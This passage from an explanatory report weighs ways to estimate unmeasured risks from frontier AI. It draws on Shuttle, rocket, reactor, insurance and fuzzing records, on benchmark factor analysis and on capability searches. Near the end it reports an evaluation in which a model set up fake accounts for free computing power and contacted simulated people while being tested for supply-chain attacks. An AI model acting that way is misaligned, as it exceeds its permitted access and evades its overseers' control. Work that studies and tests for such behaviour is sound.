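The total risk was about 5 times the known risk just before the 25th flight, which was Challenger's last, and about 3 times the known risk before the 87th. The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, but it later rose by about 80% when NASA followed a workplace safety directive to stop using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, and debris unexpectedly began to hit the vehicle more often. The changes after Columbia lowered the risk by about 35%.

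These factors measure what a detailed analysis would have missed, but some actual analyses were much worse. One estimate of the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 35, and another was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Even 1 in 1,000 is about 80 times lower than the hindsight figure for the first flight. Multiplying by 5 would have nearly corrected a careful model of the Shuttle, but the most optimistic estimate would still have been far too low. Anyone who applies the same factor to an AI risk model is assuming that the model is about as thorough as one NASA refined over nearly thirty years of flights.

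### Launch vehicles and nuclear reactors

Uncrewed rockets fail often enough that the change in risk with experience can be measured directly. Of 4,378 launch attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999, 390 failed. Benjamin and colleagues plotted the failure rates of three early launchers against flight number. The rates drop steeply at first, as engineers find and remove previously unknown causes of failure, and then decline slowly toward a mature level.

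The Soviet Union developed Soyuz and its close relative Molniya under extreme time pressure. The fitted curve for their total risk starts at 72%, about 10 times as high as the curve for their known risk, which starts at about 7%. For the American Atlas, developed under moderately strong time pressure, total risk started at about 3 times known risk. Delta's total risk started at roughly its known risk, because its designers began with an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, so most of the surprises had already occurred before Delta flew.

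On all these launchers and on the Shuttle, the total risk halved after about 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the similar pace to a shared policy of removing each cause as soon as a failure revealed it. At this pace, a launcher whose total risk starts at ten times its known risk needs nearly 130 flights to bring the total down to the known risk. Learning this way takes many failures, and the curve for Soyuz implies about 20 in the first 40 flights.

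For nuclear power, Benjamin and colleagues could use a prediction published in advance. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scope modern PRA, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2014 commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is 1 accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or 4 times the predicted rate. Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate in that early period was 10 times the prediction.

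Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known cause. At Three Mile Island, inadequate control-room instruments, which the 1975 study had not included as a factor, let a fault develop into a core melt. Chernobyl began when operators took harmful actions, a type of error that risk analyses of the time did not cover.

Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If core melts occur at random at a steady rate, three in 15,000 reactor-years are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 24,000 reactor-years to 1 in 1,700 (a 95% interval). The factor of 4 could therefore be anywhere from just under 1 to almost 12. The prediction was also for American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

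Records of ordinary equipment give factors of similar size. Hydromechanical devices were up to 12 times as likely to fail when new as when mature, and US Army equipment such as helicopters, missiles and radar was up to 6 times as likely. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of 2 to better technology, as on the Shuttle. That leaves a factor of about 6 for the hydromechanical devices and about 3 for the Army equipment, due to unknown and underappreciated causes.

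### Margin ratios for new systems

Benjamin and colleagues turn these records into guidelines for systems that have not yet operated. The *margin ratio* is the risk from unknown or underappreciated causes divided by the known risk. If K is the known risk and M is the margin ratio, the total risk is K × (1 + M). A margin ratio of 4 therefore means that the total risk is five times the known risk. The completeness factor of 0.3 in Everett and Dezfuli's example corresponds to a margin ratio of about 2.3.

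In the table, "novel design" means significantly new technology, a new combination of existing technology, scaling beyond what the designers know, or tight coupling between parts.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 cycles of operation of the same or an equivalent system, with clear signs that the risk has leveled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
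| About 1 | At most mild time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no novel design | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical management; novel design | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and novel design, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if safety had been management's top priority |
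| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical management; novel design | Shuttle, first 75 flights; loosely, reactors and human error |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management; novel design, with any scaling going well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz, first 75 flights |

Some of these entries rely heavily on judgment. Delta's record shows almost no risk from unknown causes at the start, yet the guideline for systems like Delta is a ratio of about 1. One of the entries for a ratio of 2 describes a hypothetical Shuttle program that put safety first. Time pressure, novelty and management priorities also tended to vary together across programs, so the records cannot show how much each contributes.

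Benjamin and colleagues scale the known risk by a ratio rather than adding a fixed amount, because measures against known causes often reduce the risk from unknown ones too. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage that astronauts could repair, which also protected against damage from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris. Likewise, the clearer control room instruments introduced after Three Mile Island help operators in many kinds of accident. When protection is this general, halving the known risk should roughly halve the unknown risk too, leaving the ratio unchanged.

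A fix aimed at a single scenario does not reduce the risk from unknown causes. Suppose a system has a known risk of 2% and a margin ratio of 4, so unknown causes add 8% and the total is 10%. If a narrow fix halves the known risk to 1%, applying the ratio again gives a total of 5%. But the unknown causes still contribute 8%, so the total is really 9%. Many AI safeguards are narrow. A filter that blocks questions about one class of pathogen does nothing about an ability that nobody has noticed, whereas limiting who can use the system reduces the risk from both known and unknown dangers.

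Under these guidelines, a developer that races its competitors and scales its systems beyond what its staff understand would need a margin ratio of at least 4 and perhaps as much as 9. A known risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would then become a total risk of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 1,000. But a multiplier doesn't help when a risk model includes no way for an AI system to cause a particular harm, because the estimate stays at zero even though an unlisted capability may be the only way that harm could happen.

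### How insurers allow for events not in data

Insurers have to set aside money for future claims, but their data contain only the kinds of claims that have already occurred. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, the amount must reflect the probability-weighted average of future cash flows. In principle this average includes every possible outcome, even those no insurer has experienced, which actuaries call "events not in data". Asbestos and the American pollution claims of the 1980s are the classic examples.

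*Solvency II technical provisions for general insurers* (Dreksler and colleagues, 2015), by a working party of British actuaries, defines the loading for such events as the amount added to an insurer's estimate to make it allow for all outcomes. Two insurers with identical policies may need different loadings because one has already allowed for more than the other. The loading can be negative, since a court ruling or a change in the law may also favor the insurer.

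Dreksler and colleagues found no consensus on how to calculate the loading. The method closest to a margin ratio uses the insurer's own history. If three new kinds of claim appeared in 30 years, and each cost 20% of a year's reserves, the loading would be 2%. Other insurers list current threats, such as nanotechnology or a tsunami in Florida, and give each a probability and a cost. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, suggested this as one option but warned that realistic values would be almost impossible to assign. Some insurers apply a percentage based on expert judgment, and some add nothing because they believe their existing methods already cover the gap.

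Lloyd's itself favored a statistical method, which Kirk and Krvavych (2016), in *‘ENID Loading’*, work through in detail. It assumes that the insurer's data cover only outcomes up to a certain rarity, say those that occur at least once in 20 years. The worst 5% are missing, so the average of the data is too low. The loading is the percentage that brings it up to the average of the full distribution. For a lognormal distribution, which is a common choice for insurance losses because it has a long upper tail, a simple approximation is

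loading = p / Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ) − 1

Here p is the share of outcomes that the data cover, and σ measures how spread out they are. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the standard deviation of the payments is 30% of their mean, σ is about 0.29. With p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. Subtracting σ leaves about 1.35, and 91.2% of the bell curve lies below that point. Dividing 0.95 by 0.912 gives 1.042, a loading of 4.2%.

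Data without the worst outcomes also make the payments look less variable than they are. Kirk and Krvavych correct for this and assume a somewhat heavier tail, which raises the loading to 5.7%. An insurer that expected to pay €100 million would set aside €105.7 million.

The loading depends heavily on the rarest event the data cover. If the data cover everything up to a 1-in-200-year event, Kirk and Krvavych get a loading below 0.75% for typical reserves. Working backward, they find that an insurer with a 3% loading and payments with a standard deviation of 15% in effect assumes it can foresee only events up to 1 in 12 years. Dreksler and colleagues note that there is usually very little evidence for choosing this cutoff. Kirk, who worked on the Lloyd's guidance, recalls starting from the thought that "surely it can't be a big number".

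A more basic weakness is that the method extends the tail of a familiar distribution. It can allow for a ransomware attack larger than any so far, but a new kind of crime may be unrelated to the distribution of ransomware losses. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's insurance supervisor, notes in *Solvency II* (2014) that events missing from the data need not be extreme or rare. It also tells insurers that a simple percentage uplift without justification is "not an adequate method". EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, asks insurers to consider events absent from historical data when they assess how much their assumptions matter.

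Lloyd's got indicative loadings of 3% to 5% from market data, while NASA's analysts recommend adding 100% to 900% for new systems. The gap exists partly because an insurer averages over many familiar claims, while a new rocket has no record. But a modeler who borrows a factor for AI will get very different answers depending on which field it comes from, and choosing the field is a judgment about how much risk is missing from the estimate.

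### The chance that the next case is of a new kind

A system's own record can also indicate how much is still to come. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way of estimating the probability of events that had never occurred while they were breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next case is of a new kind is

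P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of cases. Suppose an analyst has recorded 40 incidents with an AI system and sorted them into 20 kinds. Three common kinds account for 18 incidents, five kinds have occurred twice each, and 12 kinds have occurred once. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is then about 12/40, or 30%.

Of the 40 incidents, 12 were unlike any of the others. If one of the 40, picked at random, had happened last, it would therefore have had a 12 in 40 chance of being of a new kind. The next incident has nearly the same chance, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

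Ecologists use a related formula, the Chao1 estimator, to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It puts the number of unseen kinds at (n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In the example this is 0.975 × 144/10, or about 14. Together these kinds would make up 30% of incidents, or about 2% each on average.

If new kinds of incident do as much harm as familiar ones, a 30% share corresponds to a margin ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But the formula uses no information about harm, and one incident of a new kind could be worse than all 40 before it. The estimate also depends on how the analyst categorizes incidents. If 8 of the 12 single incidents are data thefts by different technical means, an analyst who groups them under "data theft" has four kinds seen once, and the estimate falls from 30% to 10%.

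### Undiscovered faults in software

Software testers can apply these formulas to millions of cases. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any exposes a fault, for example by making the program crash. If none does, the tester still needs to know how likely the next input is to reveal one. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input like an insect that ecologists catch in a rainforest, and each path through the program's code as a species.

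In one of Böhme's tests, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours on a library that browsers use to read images. None caused a crash, but 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the next input had a chance of about 7 in a million of taking a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. An input that reveals a new fault also counts as a discovery, so these chances are upper limits on the chance that the next input reveals a new fault.

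Estimates of how many paths remained were less reliable. After 12 hours, the Chao1 formula implied that the fuzzer had found 77.6% of about 6,370 paths. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408, which means the share at 12 hours had been closer to 91%.

Discoveries that arrive in clusters cause a different error. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, imagine a test in which the 100th input enters a long, rarely used part of the program. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimated probability of about 10, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, here 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth. The same correction applies to an AI incident that reveals a dozen new behaviors at once, because counting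 it as a dozen separate surprises would exaggerate the chance of another.

Even so, reaching new code is different from finding a new bug. On four programs in which the fuzzer found bugs, the average Good-Turing figure was between about 125 and 3,500 times the actual chance of finding a new bug. Lee and Böhme's estimate was closer but still at least 39 times too high. An upper limit this loose is safe to use, but it gives little information about how dangerous the undiscovered part is.

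When the search adapts to what it finds, the estimates are too low instead. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and modify them further, so each discovery makes others easier. In Böhme's test, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the result was 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates for such searches "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk". An engineer who trusts them may stop testing too early, even if reaching the required level of safety would take a test orders of magnitude longer.

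### How well frontier AI development fits the assumptions

Margin ratios require a set of comparable programs with long records. NASA's analysts had four families of launch vehicles, and most rows of their table describe only one of them. They also needed programs that had flown long enough to reach a mature level of risk. A rocket abandoned after a string of early failures never reached that level, so the record may omit the worst cases. Frontier AI development has no completed program to add to the record. Its systems are still gaining capabilities, and no one can yet use a mature risk model to look back on an early system, as Hamlin and colleagues did for the Shuttle.

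An analyst must also sort past causes into known and unknown, and hindsight makes this difficult. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as the only one of three core melts with a known cause, so the observed total rate is 3 times the known rate. They concede that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk. If it belongs in the unknown group, the known rate is zero and the ratio is undefined. The Shuttle comparison has a similar weakness because it uses present-day values for the two accident scenarios, and an analyst before the first flight might have chosen quite different ones. AI developers could do better than NASA by publishing their lists of tests and their risk estimates before each release. Later analysts could then check surprises against a dated record of what the developers were looking for.

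The decline in risk with experience depends on counting trials, and for AI it is unclear what a trial is. If every conversation counted, a popular system would pass the 125 cycles in the guidelines within seconds of its release, but those conversations would provide no evidence about a rare attempt to build a weapon. Counting each new system as a trial would be like combining launches of different vehicles into one record. The guidelines also call for evidence that the risk has leveled off, which ordinary use cannot supply for misuse that hardly anyone has attempted. For frequent, minor failures, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, developers do have repeated trials and could plot a curve much like NASA's.

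Rocket engineers could usually see that a launch had failed, and they tried to remove the cause before it led to another failure. AI developers also correct the faults they learn about, but a criminal who finds a useful capability has a strong reason to hide it, and developers cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker also responds to a repair by looking for another way in. The Shuttle's foam record shows that even a well-meant change can raise the risk, and a new AI system involves thousands of changes at once. The halving after 40 flights therefore has no clear counterpart for deliberate misuse, and even if it did, nobody would accept 20 catastrophes in order to learn from them.

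Good-Turing estimation needs a stable source of cases. A new system breaks that condition because it may behave in ways its predecessor could not. Users also break it when they connect an existing system to new tools or learn from one another how to get around its safeguards. The work on adaptive fuzzing suggests that estimates tend to be too low when the source changes in these ways. Böhme adds that the statistics apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, tests of a single AI assistant provide no estimate of the risk from groups of agents.

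The condition holds best for one system in one setting over a short period. A developer could draw a random sample of a month's conversations with the system, sort the harmful behavior into categories fixed in advance, and count the categories that appear only once. The result would estimate how often the system, in ordinary use, does something harmful of a kind not in the sample. The developer would have to draw a new sample for the next release.

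## Inferring unmeasured capabilities from measured ones

AI systems that do well on one test usually do well on others. A developer whose new system writes much better code than the last one can expect it to be better at chemistry too, before testing it. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, high scores on existing tests suggest high levels of the untested skills, so a risk estimate based on those scores already covers much of the risk from skills nobody tested. This approach needs no separate term in the model and no record of past programs, but it does require untested skills to follow the tested ones closely.

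### What SaferAI's experts infer from a benchmark task

When eliciting estimates, Murray and colleagues encourage experts to infer capabilities beyond the skills that a benchmark task requires. Each expert then considers which of these capabilities would help attackers overcome the defenses at a given step, and which defenses would still hold. When a language model stands in for an expert, it first analyzes in writing what a system able to solve the task could do, then bases its estimate on that analysis.

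In ranking the tasks, the team similarly assumes that a system that solves a hard task also solves every easier one. If that holds, a single number, the position of the hardest solved task, describes everything the benchmark measures.

In an earlier pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked a small group of cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy working malware (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). From a baseline of 25% without AI, the experts raised the probability to 30–35% for the AI systems of the time and to 40–65% for a system that could solve all of Cybench. They disagreed widely. None of the five puzzles they saw involved deploying malware inside a company, so their answers depended heavily on what else they thought such a system could do.

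Suppose two experts both raise the estimate from 25% to 45%. The first adds 5 percentage points for the coding skill that the puzzle tests and 15 for an inferred ability to evade antivirus software. The second adds 15 for coding and 5 for evasion. A new test then shows that systems able to solve the puzzle don't help with evasion. The first expert should now answer 30% and the second 40%, but the modeler has only two identical figures and perhaps a short written rationale for each, so the modeler has to ask both experts again. If evasion had its own node, the modeler could change one probability instead. Adding the new test as an extra indicator without repeating the elicitation would count evasion twice.

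Murray and colleagues accept experts' overall judgments of a step because splitting it into narrow parts forces the modeler to spell out particular pathways, which will miss some real possibilities that an overall judgment might have covered. The drawback is that each expert may picture a different mechanism behind the same number. When the team compared human experts with simulated ones, the simulated experts rated an AI able to solve all of Cybench as much less useful to attackers than the human experts did, because the benchmark contains only competition puzzles.

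### How much of the variation one factor explains

To measure how closely abilities rise together, researchers put the scores of many AI systems into a table with one row per system and one column per test. They can then use *factor analysis* to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between the columns. A related method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance, a measure of how much the systems differ. If one factor explained all the variance, researchers could calculate every score from a single number per system.

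Psychologists have studied human test scores in this way since 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance among people. The share is usually higher for AI systems. Krakauer cites a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac and adds an analysis of five well-known tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten standard benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks such as storytelling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the most varied collection of tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

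| Analysis | AI systems | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% |

The shares are only roughly comparable because the methods differ, but the highest comes from five tests that most developers report, and the lowest comes from the broadest set of tests.

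A more direct check is to predict scores and measure the error. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 AI systems to more than 109,000 questions from 163 tasks. For a system new to their predictive model, 16 well-chosen questions were enough to predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. This is the best evidence that untested skills can be inferred. But Krumdick and colleagues had already given those tasks to 55 other systems, so they knew how hard each task was and which abilities it required. No such data exist for a capability that nobody tests. Their main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although a preliminary check suggested that the results carry over.

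Some of the correlation between test scores comes from mixing old and new systems. Among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, height is a poor predictor of vocabulary. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. A developer wants to know how a new system differs from its contemporaries, so correlations within one period are more relevant. Krakauer found that the first component of scores on four tests explained 92% of the variance among eight systems released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four systems released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four systems are too few to establish a trend.

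Some of the variance that general ability leaves unexplained is systematic. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks, and settled on one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers only slightly better than a single factor did, with an average error of 0.21 against 0.23. But the separate factors can move in opposite directions as models grow, with progress on one benchmark accompanying a decline on another. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that systems unusually strong on GPQA, a test of expert scientific knowledge, tend to be unusually strong on MMLU-Pro, another knowledge test, even after allowing for general ability. To predict an untested skill, a modeler should therefore use the most closely related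 test as well as the overall score.

### From a general score to an untested skill

A *latent variable* is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe. In the simplest model of test scores, each AI system has a hidden ability θ and each question has a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

α measures how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If a system's ability equals the question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If α is 1 and ability is two units above difficulty, the chance is 88%. Epoch AI fits a curve of this shape to each benchmark, which turns a system's general score into an expected score on that benchmark. Without test results to fit, an analyst must guess both how hard the skill is and how closely it depends on general ability.

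Even a good prediction of an untested skill can leave a wide range of possible levels. Suppose AI systems would average 50 points on the skill, with a standard deviation of 15, and the skill's correlation with general ability is 0.7. General ability then explains 0.7², or about half, of the variance in the skill. If a new system scores two standard deviations above average in general ability, the best prediction for its skill is 50 + 0.7 × 2 × 15, or 71 points. The standard deviation of the prediction error is 15 × √(1 − 0.49), or about 11 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the system's true level is between 50 and 92 points, which is anywhere from average to outstanding.

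Suppose also that the skill becomes dangerous at 95 points. A risk model that uses only the best prediction would classify the system as safe, but there is about a 1 in 80 chance that the skill is past the threshold. With 50 such untested skills and independent prediction errors, the chance that at least one is past it is 47%. If the correlation were 0.9, so that general ability explained 81% of the variance, the chance would fall to 0.3% for one skill and 14% for at least one of 50. Assuming independence probably overstates the chances for 50 skills, since related skills tend to be unusually strong together.

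*Residual variance*, the variance that the common factor does not explain, therefore matters most for a rare dangerous skill. Predictions that are 10 points too high and 10 points too low cancel out over many systems for an ordinary skill, but not for one that causes harm only above a high threshold. A system 40 points below that threshold is no safer than one 20 points below it, while a system above it may enable a catastrophe. This makes an average error of 7 points a poor guide to how often a prediction misses a danger.

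Attackers can also choose among systems, and will pick the one that is best at the skill. If ten available systems have the same general score and independent errors, the chance that at least one is past the threshold is 12%.

### Why similar systems differ

The bell curve in the example treats the residual as chance, but developers can create large residuals by deciding what to train for. Epoch AI's second component separates systems that are good at agentic work, such as operating a computer, from those that are better at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models are at the agentic end, which is why the component is called "Claudiness", and GPT-5 and other OpenAI models are at the other. The component is only borderline statistically significant, but it matches Anthropic's apparent priorities, and the difference matters to an attacker who needs an AI to operate a computer.

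Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the system better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark data look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

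The two worlds differ most on skills nobody tests or pays for. In a deep world, skill at designing a nerve agent rises with skill at designing a drug. In a contingent world it may not, and the common factor is a poor guide to it because that factor comes entirely from skills developers work on. *AGC-Bench* finds the same pattern on less usual tests, but users ask for stories too, so developers have reason to work on that skill as well. *ADELE technical blog* raises the related objection that factor analysis can reveal the structure of ability only if the tests cover most of its relevant aspects. That may explain why one analysis from 2023 found three factors and another found only one.

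A security case from April 2026 leaves open whether general capability scores can warn of a specific dangerous skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a new general-purpose model from Anthropic as strong across the board but "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) calls its ability to turn software flaws into working attacks a step change over earlier leading models. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, scores on those general skills gave some warning. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that the more likely cause is targeted reinforcement learning, in which a model practices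 tasks and earns rewards for success. In that case, the training plan would have been a better warning than any general score, but outsiders rarely see such plans.

Even scores from the same field may not measure the skill that matters most. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equaled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but two models with equal scores at finding flaws may differ in their ability to combine them.

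*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. It measured their hazardous knowledge, the resistance of their safeguards, and how usable their harmful answers were when the safeguards failed. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, though estimates from only 12 models are rough. Even the highest correlation leaves more than two-thirds of the variance unexplained, so a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge is a weak guide to how much practical help a model would give.

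Experts who infer broader capabilities may also assume that skills found together in people are found together in AI models. But a model that can solve a hard security puzzle might fail to find a button on a screen, which would be easy for a person with the same security skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, and it therefore replaces the single scale with four skill axes. An AI system could also find something easy that every human expert finds hard.

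### Searching for capabilities nobody listed

Developers can also leave fewer capabilities unmeasured by searching for them. In *red-teaming*, people or AI systems try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. The search is open-ended if the searchers also choose what to look for. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, note that most automated red-teaming extends known safety checks and does not create new tasks that might reveal unknown abilities.

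Their own system uses one AI model, the "scientist", to explore another, the "subject". The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new family of tasks and writes the code to score it. It discards any proposal that is too similar to existing ones. The subject attempts the tasks several times, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

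With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, including code debugging, legal interpretation and puzzles. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. Over the whole run, 27% of proposals were new, and by the end about 20% still were, so the search was far from exhausted. Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, which may reflect the scientist's tendencies as much as the subject's abilities.

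Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores mostly agreed with the human scores (F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, which is a serious weakness in a search for dangerous skills because the scorer could miss expert-level successes.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses a language model to divide a field into capabilities, and software to place them on a map where similar descriptions are close together. The method tests some capabilities, estimates scores for the rest from nearby capabilities, and chooses the next test where it would be most informative. This covers a field with fewer tests, but the map includes only capabilities that the language model listed. Two capabilities with similar descriptions may also differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system.

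Another approach is to compare a new model with an older one and examine only the differences. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes AI agents for this work. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the internal features of two models, meaning the patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. One comparison can flag thousands of candidate differences. The researchers validated a few by strengthening or suppressing a feature and checking how the model's answers changed. One feature controlled pro-government censorship in two Chinese models, and the tool found it in all five repeated runs.

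These findings are about political slant and refusals rather than dangerous skills, and the researchers had not yet applied the tool to frontier models. A comparison also cannot reveal a capability that both models share. If testers missed a capability in the old model and treat that model as a trusted reference, the comparison won't reveal it in the new one either.

### What a search that finds nothing rules out

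A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found the capability if it were there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a system has a certain dangerous capability, and let d be the probability that the search would detect it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after it finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability that a model has a capability is p before a search, and the search would find the capability with probability d if it were present. If p is 10% and d is 90%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If d is 30%, it lowers it only to about 7%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives the number of hours or prompts but no estimate of d.

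Random sampling supports a more precise but narrower claim. If a model shows no dangerous behavior on 3,000 tasks drawn at random from some source, a tester can be 95% confident that it would show such behavior on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks from that source. This bound may not hold for the tasks attackers give the model, because attackers do not choose tasks at random.

A small change in what a test covers can make a large difference to what testers find. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) mainly covers one type of behavior, attacks on software that other programs depend on. When the testers added scenarios to cover more types of behavior, the model also set up fake accounts to get free computing power and contacted simulated people for help. The testers think it very unlikely that they have found all the relevant behavior.

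Developers can estimate d, the chance that a search finds a skill the model has, for skills they already understand. They can train a hidden skill into a copy of a model, give the copy to searchers who do not know what the skill is, and count how often they find it. The resulting rate applies to skills that somebody thought of hiding, but d may be zero for a capability that nobody has thought of. For example, if an AI system could guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure by watching through a camera, a text-only search would never reveal it. If the estimated probability that the system had this skill was 10% before the search, it would still be 10% after a million prompts.

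## Refusing to give the remainder a single probability

The approaches so far all produce a single probability for the unmeasured remainder, or a distribution that can be averaged to give one. Even a search for dangerous capabilities can only lower a probability the analyst already had in mind. Some statisticians and philosophers think nobody can assign a probability to a possibility that nobody has described. They would leave it undefined, state their results only relative to the list of described possibilities, or report a range. The dispute is older than AI and began with scientific hypotheses rather than accidents.

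### "Something else" as a hypothesis

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, or initial probability, of hypothesis H, and P(E | H) is the likelihood, or the probability of evidence E if H is true. To get P(E), the analyst multiplies prior by likelihood for every possible hypothesis and adds the results, which requires a complete list of hypotheses.

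In *The “catch-all” factor*, a discussion published in 1962, the statistician Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Leonard Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the likelihood of the data given "something else" is particularly vague, but thought the addition workable as long as we can honestly tell ourselves that "something else" is rather improbable.

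Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Suppose we give a 60% chance to a fair penny, 30% to a biased one that lands heads nine times in ten, and 10% to something else. The penny then lands heads five times in a row. The likelihood of this is about 0.03 for the fair penny and 0.59 for the biased one, but for "something else" it could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, the probability of the biased penny rises to 90%. If it is 1, that probability rises only to 60%, and "something else" gets 34%. In both cases the biased penny is about nine times as probable as the fair one. We can therefore use the data to compare the listed hypotheses with each other, but not to get odds on one of them against what Barnard called "the rest of the universe".

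Savage's condition does limit the effect of the unknown likelihood. If we had given "something else" only 1% and kept the other two in proportion, the probability of the biased penny would be between 86% and 90%, whatever the unknown likelihood. But a team that models ransomware with two of the 24 benchmarks it examined can hardly assume that everything else is improbable.

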